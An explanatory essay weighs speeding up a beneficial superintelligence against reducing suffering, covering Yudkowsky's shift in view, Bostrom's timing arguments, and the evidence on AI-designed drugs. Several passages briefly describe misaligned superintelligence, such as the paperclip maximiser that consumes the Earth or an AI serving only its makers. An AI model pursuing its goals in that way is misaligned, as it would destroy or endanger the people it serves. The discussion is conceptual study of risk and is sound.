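# Hastening a beneficial AI singularity or reducing suffering: how the two priorities conflict

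## What are the two priorities, and how did they come apart?

Some people who want to do as much good as possible think the best way is to build a machine far more intelligent than any human, make sure it is benevolent, and do so soon. Such a machine could end disease, poverty and early death, and each year of delay means more deaths. Others put reducing suffering first. Some of them focus on people and animals in pain today, while others worry more about the far larger amount of suffering that advanced technology might one day create. Around 2000, the same few writers held both priorities and saw no tension between them. Today the two lead to different advice about where to give money, what to work on, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

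### The terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. The scientific community achieves things that no single person could, but it does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

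The usual route to superintelligence in this literature is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by AI systems that improve AI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve itself would then find further improvements, and so on until it far surpassed human intelligence. Later writers called this "the singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word slightly more broadly to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any technical means, but in arguments about speed, "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mostly refer to the same event.

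"Friendly AI" is the older name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humans and other sentient beings. Researchers now call such an AI "aligned". The standard example of the opposite is Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any malice, it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

An existential risk is the risk of an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be such an event. An s-risk (the s stands for suffering) is the risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering could occur even in a rich, stable civilisation in no danger of extinction, for example one that spread through space and ran trillions of simulated minds in constant pain.

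How much either risk counts depends partly on population ethics, the study of moral choices that affect who will exist. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how existing people fare (and, on some versions, those who will exist anyway). A doctor who cures a sick child does good on this view, but a couple who conceive a happy child don't make the world better simply by adding someone to it. On the impersonal or total view, the couple's child counts too, and extinction is a loss of every good life that would have followed. A suffering-focused view gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who holds it would spare one person a year of agony rather than create a thousand contented people. These ideas can be combined, for instance by caring a great deal about people in the distant future but mainly about preventing their suffering.

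### "As fast as possible"

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published an essay online called "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), where he gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

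It is hard to establish how far the end of death and suffering was his reason. The copies of the essay in circulation are revisions from 2000 or later, so the posts he wrote in the same weeks as the original are better evidence for 1996, and suffering plays a small part in them. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter to an admirer of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), Yudkowsky (1996) remarked that people who could redesign their minds would have no reason to feel pain, and he mentioned this alongside better short-term memory and faster thought. Most of the letter concerned a calculation that starts from computers doubling in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, each doubling takes eighteen months of their own, ever faster, time, so the doublings take 18 calendar months, then 9, then 4.5, and the series adds up to 36. On this reasoning,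 computing power goes to infinity three years after computers match human researchers. He put the brain at 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and the computers of the day at 10<sup>12</sup>, a gap of about seventeen doublings or twenty-five years, and arrived at a singularity in roughly 2025. He also called these arguments "totally implausible", because real growth runs into limits and because, on the other side, the calculation leaves out what smarter minds might think of. The essay's opening, as quoted by Papworth (2005) in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, has a two-year doubling time, the date 2021, and the comment "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

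Yudkowsky gave his reasons for hurrying most openly in December 1996, in a reply to people on the list who found all this a little religious. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that beings smarter than humans would solve in seconds the problems that humans were debating, so the sensible course was to make such beings quickly and let them "handle everything else", which presumably included suffering. He left the question of whether the singularity would be a good thing for afterwards, and considered the answer "almost certainly" enough for planning purposes.

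Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had got large parts of the essay wrong. He had been sure that superintelligences would be ethical and that he would therefore survive. He still thought they would be ethical, but he now accepted that they might take humanity apart for its atoms. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of these outcomes ranged from 0% to 90%, because some generation would have to face the choice eventually and there was no point in putting it off. Nobody whose main aim was to save living people from death could be so relaxed about that range, so the singularity was, at least in 1998, an end in itself for him.

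Compassion becomes more prominent in Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a kind of manifesto that he revised until April 2001. It defines a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. He wrote that 150,000 humans die every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He listed child abuse, pain, poverty, torture and much else, and declared that he was working to stop all of it permanently. He added that this was how he had come to the subject. In his 1998 account, he had instead said that a sentence by Vinge about the limits of human foresight showed him what to do with his life. Both accounts may be true, but only the later one ties the singularity to the relief of suffering.

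Even in the *Principles*, though, he argued for *speed* mostly on other grounds. He thought someone would sooner or later build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would leave the species with the same options, while many people then living would die of old age (all four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to survive). He also argued that any attempt to enforce a delay would drive the work into secrecy, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists. Only the point about old age concerns what happens to individuals in the meantime. His target dates came from the fear of superweapons. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before a war fought with nanotechnology could sterilise the planet.

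### Bostrom's argument of 2003

Bostrom's paper is shorter and more sober, and its argument has the same structure. He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or help to solve, including disease, poverty, environmental destruction and "unnecessary suffering of all kinds". He added that it could give people an indefinite lifespan. He also warned that its makers might get its goals wrong, build it to serve only themselves, or end up with a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

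That conclusion follows from the order in which dangerous technologies arrive, not from the list of benefits. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both nanotechnology and, later, superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology, so humanity has to survive only the risk from superintelligence. If, for illustration, nanotechnology carried a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk, developing superintelligence first would give an 80% chance of survival, while developing nanotechnology first would give 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

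The comparison assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it comes, and here the argument is fragile. If the extra years allowed researchers to bring its risk down from 20% to 10%, the slower path would give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and would be slightly the better one. With these numbers the break-even point is a risk of about 11%. Everything therefore hangs on how much safety research gains from time, and on how dangerous the rest of the world is while it waits. Bostrom's phrase "with great care" covers a good part of this without saying how much care, or how many years of it. (In another paper of the same year, "Astronomical Waste", he came down firmly for safety over speed.)

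So for both writers, reducing suffering was much of the reason to want a beneficial singularity, while the urgency came largely from a race against another technology. Anyone who doubts that there is such a race has to justify speed solely by the deaths, suffering and lost benefits that accumulate during a delay. Those losses are real, but they have to be weighed against the risk, and people with different values will reach different conclusions.

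### Yudkowsky turns round

By the time Bostrom's paper appeared, Yudkowsky no longer favored developing AI at full speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. He had already accepted that an AI had to be made friendly, but he wrote that he had not really believed the project could fail and kill everyone. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed and tolerating the risk of a basic mistake, and he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller. He decided to refuse to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

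Nothing in that account suggests he had stopped wanting an end to death and misery. His estimate of the odds changed, and with it his view of what an early attempt would bring. In 2000 he had wanted the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI, but the institute came to describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. By March 2023 he was calling in *Time* magazine for AI development to stop. In passages copied to a discussion forum (jacquesthibs, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*), he noted that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of that year, and guessed that making superhuman intelligence safe could take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone.

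### Four goals

People who talk about "the singularity" and "less suffering" may want any of four things. The first is speed, meaning that superintelligence arrives earlier. The second is safety, meaning a lower chance of existential catastrophe. The third is near-term relief, meaning less suffering for people and animals alive now or in the next few decades. The fourth is preventing s-risks. In 1996 Yudkowsky asked for speed and assumed that the rest would follow, which helps show why the four goals looked like one.

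Speed improves safety in Bostrom's case, where a quick superintelligence prevents some other disaster. It can also do so in a race, because a careful team may have to hurry if a careless one will otherwise get there first. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made this point in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He argued that a full solution to friendliness would probably take longer than the first powerful AI, so whoever insisted on having the solution first was unlikely to win. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless you know the place is good. That is right about a team that has no idea how to make its machine safe, but less convincing about one that is somewhat safer than its rivals, which is how most real teams would describe themselves. Outside such races, the two goals conflict whenever faster progress would leave too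 little time for safety research.

A fast singularity would also relieve more suffering than any previous effort in history, provided that the AI is friendly, that it arrives while today's sufferers are alive, and that its benefits reach them. About 150,000 people die each day, so about 55 million would die during a one-year delay, though even a superintelligence would not prevent all of those deaths immediately. Speed and near-term relief conflict mostly because they compete for money and people's careers. Money donated to AI research can't also buy malaria nets, and a cure that arrives in ten years doesn't help a child who has malaria this year.

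Anyone who wants near-term relief from suffering also has reason to want safe AI, since a catastrophe would kill the people whom relief is supposed to help. This holds even on a strict person-affecting view. The two priorities conflict when safety requires waiting. A pause long enough to meaningfully reduce the risk would leave many patients without treatments that an aligned superintelligence could have given them. Yudkowsky's grandparents are a fair example of the people such a delay would harm.

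S-risks are different because a technology that works can cause them. Bostrom mentioned in 2003, as a technical point, that once someone has built the first artificial mind, copying it costs almost nothing, so such minds could quickly become numerous. If they can suffer, a faster singularity brings forward the means of producing suffering on an enormous scale and leaves less time to settle how such minds should be treated. Speed would help prevent s-risks only if an early superintelligence prevented something worse, such as a later one controlled by a cruel government.

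People most easily confuse preventing s-risks with safety, and the practical work overlaps because both require developers who can determine what their systems will try to do. But a civilisation can survive and still contain immense suffering. In Bostrom's case of a superintelligence that serves only its makers, the system does what they ask and humanity survives, but everyone else's fate depends on the makers' character. The paperclip machine, by contrast, would be a complete existential catastrophe but might leave rather little suffering, unless it found a use for minds that can suffer. Someone who ranks extinction as the worst outcome will therefore sometimes want different safeguards from someone who ranks mass suffering as the worst.

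Near-term relief and the prevention of s-risks are both called reducing suffering. They appeal to the same sympathies and compete for the same donations. Relief produces results that can be counted within a few years, while work on s-risks is a bet on a remote possibility with far more at stake. The two would support each other if, say, better treatment of farm animals today made later societies more willing to protect artificial minds, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

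### Why the choice is now practical

Individual companies can now measure the pace of AI development and, to some degree, choose it. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to internal data for about eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI's help. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for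 AI-accelerated progress. That threshold is two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate within one year, either observed or expected, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and it has not published enough of its forecasts for anyone else to judge them. AI that speeds up the making of better AI is the mechanism Good described in 1965, although a doubled pace is still far from an intelligence explosion. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and to slow down only once the rest of the industry agrees to do so.

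## How much suffering could advanced AI relieve, how soon and for whom?

The case for speed depends on how much harm a delay would do. That depends on how many of the deaths that now occur each day an advanced AI would prevent, how much other suffering it would relieve, and how many years after its arrival the help would come. Two essays describe the most attractive version of what such an AI could do, though neither author concluded that developers should build it as fast as they can.

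### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs in enough copies to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is close to a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Amodei does not think it would transform the world within days, because building hardware and growing cells would still take time.

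Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. The same few researchers often make them, frequently with little money, and often years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent limits progress. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of talented researchers could work on them in parallel. He guesses that powerful AI would speed them up at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of biomedical progress in 5 to 10. He is very skeptical about a hundred years of progress in one, because experiments take time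 and researchers have to repeat them. He expects cures or prevention for most mental illness on the same 5-to-10-year timetable.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers at the time could have studied many odd features of bacteria, and identifying the useful one might have taken lab work as much as insight, even though the choice is obvious in hindsight.

The journalist Kelsey Piper had made a similar case in 2023 in "The Costs of Caution", a reply to a critic of the proposed moratorium on AI who had pointed out that people with terminal illnesses can't wait for it to end. Besides the 150,000 deaths a day, she cited the five million families a year who bury a child under five, the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty and the tens of billions of animals on factory farms. If AI could do everything that scientists do, she argued, the world would go from tens of thousands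 of top biomedical researchers to hundreds of millions, and a cure for cancer that had been expected in 2200 would have a good chance of arriving within years. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted developers to slow down because she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high.

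Amodei has moved in the same direction. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 follow-up, discusses the dangers of the same powerful AI, including misalignment, misuse and the concentration of power. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complained that Amodei still treated pushing ahead with capabilities as the only option. By September, however, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. So the two people who have perhaps done most to explain the benefits of advanced AI both think some delay is worthwhile.

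### What AI speeds up

A discovery relieves suffering only after someone has turned it into a treatment, shown in trials that it works, won approval for it, manufactured enough of it and delivered it to the people who need it.

AI has greatly shortened parts of the first step. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment in which Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Such binders are the starting point for many protein-based drugs, and a specialist used to need weeks or months for each target.

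Laboratory work has not kept up with the supply of hypotheses to test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), which draws on an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly half of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Codreanu and his colleagues, most of whom work for Google or Google DeepMind, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results. The time savings and the backlog are both self-reported, but scientists who enjoy using AI have no obvious reason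 to invent a backlog.

How much physical work limits progress varies by field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified some 207,000 research sessions and modelled how AI might affect scientific output. It estimated that current models could roughly double output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every step except physical work could raise it 15 or 16 times. The estimated gains are smaller in biology and chemistry, where much of the work happens at a bench. The paper presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

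Blekhman calculates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Physical steps can go faster too, but mostly when someone pays for laboratories. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable that can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. The others include rapid synthesis, quality control and tests in cells and mice, and the company had to build facilities for them.

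Most of the wait for a new medicine comes after discovery. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the company Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to a finished molecule, which typically takes four to five years. Trials of cancer drugs take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. If a cancer drug saved as much time in discovery as Insilico's did, the whole process would take about twelve years instead of fifteen, and it would still take almost eleven if discovery were instant.

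Fewer failures would help more than faster discovery. Drugs usually go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests for safety, phase II checks for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with the alternative in a larger group. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) quotes figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showing that about 70% of drugs pass phase I, 33% of those pass phase II, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase III. At these rates, about 6 drugs in 100 pass all three. If AI raised the phase I rate to 85%, between 7 and 8 would. If it doubled the phase II rate instead, almost 13 would. A better understanding of disease would help most in phase II.

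Amodei replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge number of patients to detect a small benefit. Drugs with large effects go through much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If powerful AI found drugs that worked as well as those vaccines, the whole process might realistically take a year. His point about trials is fair, but it assumes that AI will find equally effective drugs for cancer, dementia and depression. The vaccine trials also moved quickly because the pandemic brought government money, plenty of volunteers and enough infections to show a difference early.

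### The first drugs designed with AI

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. One of the most advanced candidates is Insilico's rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a stiffening of the lungs that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. AI both identified the drug's target and designed the molecule. The phase IIa trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. IntuitionLabs, citing the published results, reports that after twelve weeks patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Each group was small because the patients were divided among several doses and the placebo, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug prolongs life.

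Insilico treated the first patient in rentosertib's phase III trial in September 2026. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, so the final results can't arrive before late 2027. The drug entered phase I in 2021. Most people diagnosed that year will have died before the trial ends, even if the drug works very well.

In September 2026 researchers also published an analysis of the phase IIa trial. It used six "proteomic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* that the drug appeared to lower patients' predicted age. Amodei noted that drugs against ageing need a faster test than waiting decades for people to die, and these clocks might provide one. But researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that those whose predicted age falls stay healthy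 for longer.

The record of AI-designed drugs is mixed. By the end of 2023, 24 molecules designed with AI had completed phase I and 21 had succeeded, almost 90%, compared with older industry estimates of 40 to 65%. In phase II the success rate dropped to about 40%, which is no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* plausibly suggests that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules, which is mostly what phase I tests, but not yet at picking targets that matter for the disease. The phase I advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the AI programmes worked on familiar biology, where safety problems are rarer, and the gap is much smaller if the comparison is the FDA's figure of 70% for ordinary drugs.

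There have also been failures. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. By contrast, Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a phase III trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But many people would not call it an AI drug, because its discoverers began around 2016 with physics-based simulation and a target that other researchers had already validated.

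*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a review in a leading journal that called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of their medicines have got past phase II trials. Part of the trouble is that measurements from cells are often too messy for a model to learn much from, and nobody is sure that better software can clean them up.

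This evidence doesn't refute Amodei, because today's trials test molecules that companies designed years ago with far weaker systems, while he is describing an AI that would run the whole research process, including choosing experiments and inventing new instruments. Most drugs that the models of 2026 help design will get their trial results in the 2030s. That delay also counts against a common argument for faster AI, that slowing the most advanced models would delay life-saving medicines, because the medicines that reach patients over the next several years will come from molecules that already exist.

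In the meantime, making drug ideas easier to generate may only lengthen the queue for trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase II to a slow, single-lane toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. Several companies hope to ease this bottleneck by simulating trials before they run them, KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports. Better prediction would be valuable. Novartis expected a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy to earn $5 billion a year at its peak, but the drug then missed its goal in a late-stage trial. However, a simulation can only be as good as the biological knowledge built into it, and such drugs fail because that knowledge is incomplete.

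Piper's argument still holds in the long run despite all of these delays. Suppose that human scientists working alone would cure cancer in 2200, and that an AI able to replace them arrives in 2035. Even if trials and factory building then took ten years, the cure would come about 150 years sooner. For a patient who is ill in 2035, though, the ten-year delay matters more than the 150 years gained. Bottlenecks therefore greatly limit what advanced AI can do for people who are already old or sick when it arrives, even though they reduce its eventual benefit only slightly.

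### Who would benefit?

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about biology. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched richer countries and did little for poorer ones. Corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve by reasoning than scientific problems are, and some people will refuse treatments that work. He is still optimistic about medicine, because new drugs have generally reached patients once developed.

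New treatments have often reached poor patients late. Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective drug combinations in 1996, at a cost of more than $10,000 a year, but most Africans who needed the drugs did not get them until well into the 2000s. Many of the five million young children who die each year die of malaria, pneumonia or diarrhoea, for which cheap prevention or treatment already exists. Their families lack money, clinics and clean water, and advanced AI will not fix that unless somebody pays for it.

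Invention can make delivery easier, though. Smallpox was a good candidate for eradication partly because its vaccine worked after a single dose and could survive without refrigeration. An AI that designed a malaria vaccine with those properties would do more for the poor than one that designed a better daily pill. Advanced AI might also make whole economies richer, as Amodei hopes, or nearly all the gains might go to the owners of the machines. Which happens depends on politics and prices at least as much as on when the AI arrives.

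AI could either reduce or increase the suffering of farmed animals. Piper hoped that better meat alternatives would let people shut down factory farms. AI could help design proteins with the right taste and texture, or cheaper nutrients for growing meat from cells, using much the same tools as drug design. The products would still have to compete with chicken, which is cheap and takes far more animals per kilo than beef. Competing with it depends largely on building factories and running them well, where AI has been less useful so far.

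Farmers can also use AI, with cameras and microphones, to detect a lame cow or a coughing pig early, which spares the animal some pain. But the same tools reduce losses from disease, one of the few things that make crowding expensive, and let one worker look after more animals. This makes meat cheaper, so people buy more of it. People also generally buy more meat as they get richer. Unless good alternatives arrive at the same time, the future that Amodei wants for poor countries could therefore add billions of animals to factory farms.

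A superintelligence could presumably make meat without animals, as cheaply as people wanted, but whether it did would depend on what its makers asked for. If it served the present wishes of most people, who eat meat and seldom think about the farms it comes from, it might run those farms very efficiently. An AI whose goals took account of all sentient beings would act differently. For animals, which of these two AIs is built matters much more than whether it arrives in 2030 or 2035.

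Wild animals are far more numerous still, and many of them die of hunger, parasites or predators soon after birth. People have occasionally helped them, though usually for their own sake. European governments cleared rabies from foxes across much of the continent without AI, by scattering bait that contained vaccine. But preventing one cause of death often leaves more animals to starve, and nobody understands ecosystems well enough to predict the results of helping on a large scale. Wild animals' suffering is perhaps the clearest case of suffering that only a superintelligence could relieve, though hardly anyone would ask it to.

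### What a year's delay would cost

Delaying superintelligence prolongs only the suffering that nothing else would have relieved in the meantime. Bed nets and vaccines require only money, not AI. Specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can help researchers find new drugs even though they can't plan, write software or take over a company. Researchers found the drug zasocitinib using simulation methods that are now about ten years old.

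Codreanu and his colleagues found that scientists use specialised and general AI systems for different, complementary tasks. Specialised models make predictions in a particular field, while general ones such as Gemini help with analysis, code and writing. If general models stopped improving, some research with specialised tools would also slow down, but it would not stop, and today's general models would still be available. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific messages. Scientists could evidently get much more out of the AI they already have.

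The work left for superintelligence alone is the work that would otherwise take human scientists many decades, above all reversing ageing and curing the least understood brain diseases. The loss from delaying it could be enormous, but today's daily death toll is the wrong measure of that loss. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and its medicines would reach most people in 2040. Those who die in 2030 would have died anyway. If both came a year later, the people who lost out would be those whom the medicines would have saved in 2040. If those medicines would prevent 30 million deaths a year, and medicines developed without superintelligence would by then prevent 10 million, the year's delay would lead to about 20 million more deaths, not the 55 million obtained by multiplying today's daily death toll by 365.

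These numbers are invented, and better estimates of the loss could be higher or lower. Still, twenty million deaths would be a terrible loss if a year of caution achieved nothing. The loss also grows steeply with the extra life each survivor would gain, which might be a few decades or, if superintelligence ended ageing, something like the 1,400-year life expectancy that Bostrom assumes in his recent work on timing.

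## How much risk would be worth taking to get superintelligence sooner?

People will die waiting for a superintelligence that could have saved them, but launching one before anyone knows how to control it might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these dangers by working out which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives. He starts from the 170,000 people who now die each day. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it he will die fairly soon anyway, so he has to consider how dangerous the operation is and whether a better surgeon will become available before his heart fails. Bostrom objects to the popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because someone who refuses to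 play Russian roulette goes home safely.

The calculation is based on a strict person-affecting view and counts only how long existing people live and, in some versions, how well. It also leaves out animals and any AI systems that can suffer. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and he wanted to know what it implies.

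### Now or never

In the simplest version, the only options are to launch superintelligence at once or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

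That threshold shows only when launching raises life expectancy. At a 96% risk, launching gives an average of 56 more years of life, compared with 40 without it. But that average combines a 4% chance of living for more than a millennium with a 96% chance of dying almost immediately, and hardly anyone would agree to an operation on those terms. Bostrom told a critic that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

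The acceptable risk also depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%. A delay in the benefits matters much less. If the new medicines took ten years to reach people after the launch, the threshold would still be about 96%.

### How long to wait

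In practice there is a third option, which is to launch later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. Call the yearly death rate before the launch m<sub>0</sub>, the rate after a successful launch m<sub>1</sub>, and the risk that a launch kills everyone p. Suppose that p falls at a rate r. (This is a continuous rate, so if the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.)

Now consider waiting a little longer. For each year of waiting, the average person gets one more year of ordinary life, and the chance of a successful launch goes up by rp. Success is worth 1/m<sub>1</sub> years, so the gain is 1 + rp/m<sub>1</sub>. But a fraction m<sub>0</sub> of people die during the year, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p of the long life, so the loss is m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)/m<sub>1</sub>. The gain equals the loss when

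p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

Waiting is better than launching only while the risk is above this level. The paper's first appendix restates this result as a waiting time, t = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)], where p<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today.

With m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. If launching today carried a 50% risk, the risk would take 9.4 years to fall to that threshold. About a fifth of the people now alive would die in the meantime, but waiting would still give a life expectancy, measured from today, of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

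Faster progress shortens the wait because the work is finished sooner. With r = 1 (the risk falls by 63% a year), the threshold is 2.4% and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is about three years. Very slow progress also shortens the wait. With r = 0.01, the threshold is 69%, so at a risk of 50% people should launch at once. The longest wait from 50% is less than ten years, and it occurs when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year.

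On this view, hopeless safety research is a reason to hurry, though that may seem perverse. The only people who count will die anyway, and waiting makes sense for them only if it adds enough safety to justify the deaths in the meantime. People who repeated the calculation every year would still launch eventually, rather than postpone forever as one reader feared, because the rule sets a level of risk instead of a date, and the risk keeps falling.

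The assumed death rate is a more serious problem. If one person in 40 died each year, there would be about 560,000 deaths a day. The real number is 170,000, or roughly 0.76% of the population a year, because most people are fairly young and have most of their remaining 40 years ahead of them. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts far too many deaths in the next couple of decades, which makes waiting look worse than it is. With 0.76% in the formula, the threshold falls from 19% to 6%, and the wait from a 50% risk grows from 9.4 years to 20. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best answer is somewhere in between. Still, Bostrom's finding that the best delay is typically "a single-digit number of years" depends a good deal on this simplification.

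### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three assumptions in turn. The first is a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year of life count for 3% less than the year before it. The second is that life after the launch is twice as good as life today, and the third is that people are averse to risk. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

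| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters more than the table suggests. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while one of 40 years is worth 18. The now-or-never threshold then drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing the 900th year of a life as much as next year. It is unclear whether people should value them equally. Most people are impatient, but many philosophers consider it irrational to care less about a year merely because it comes later.

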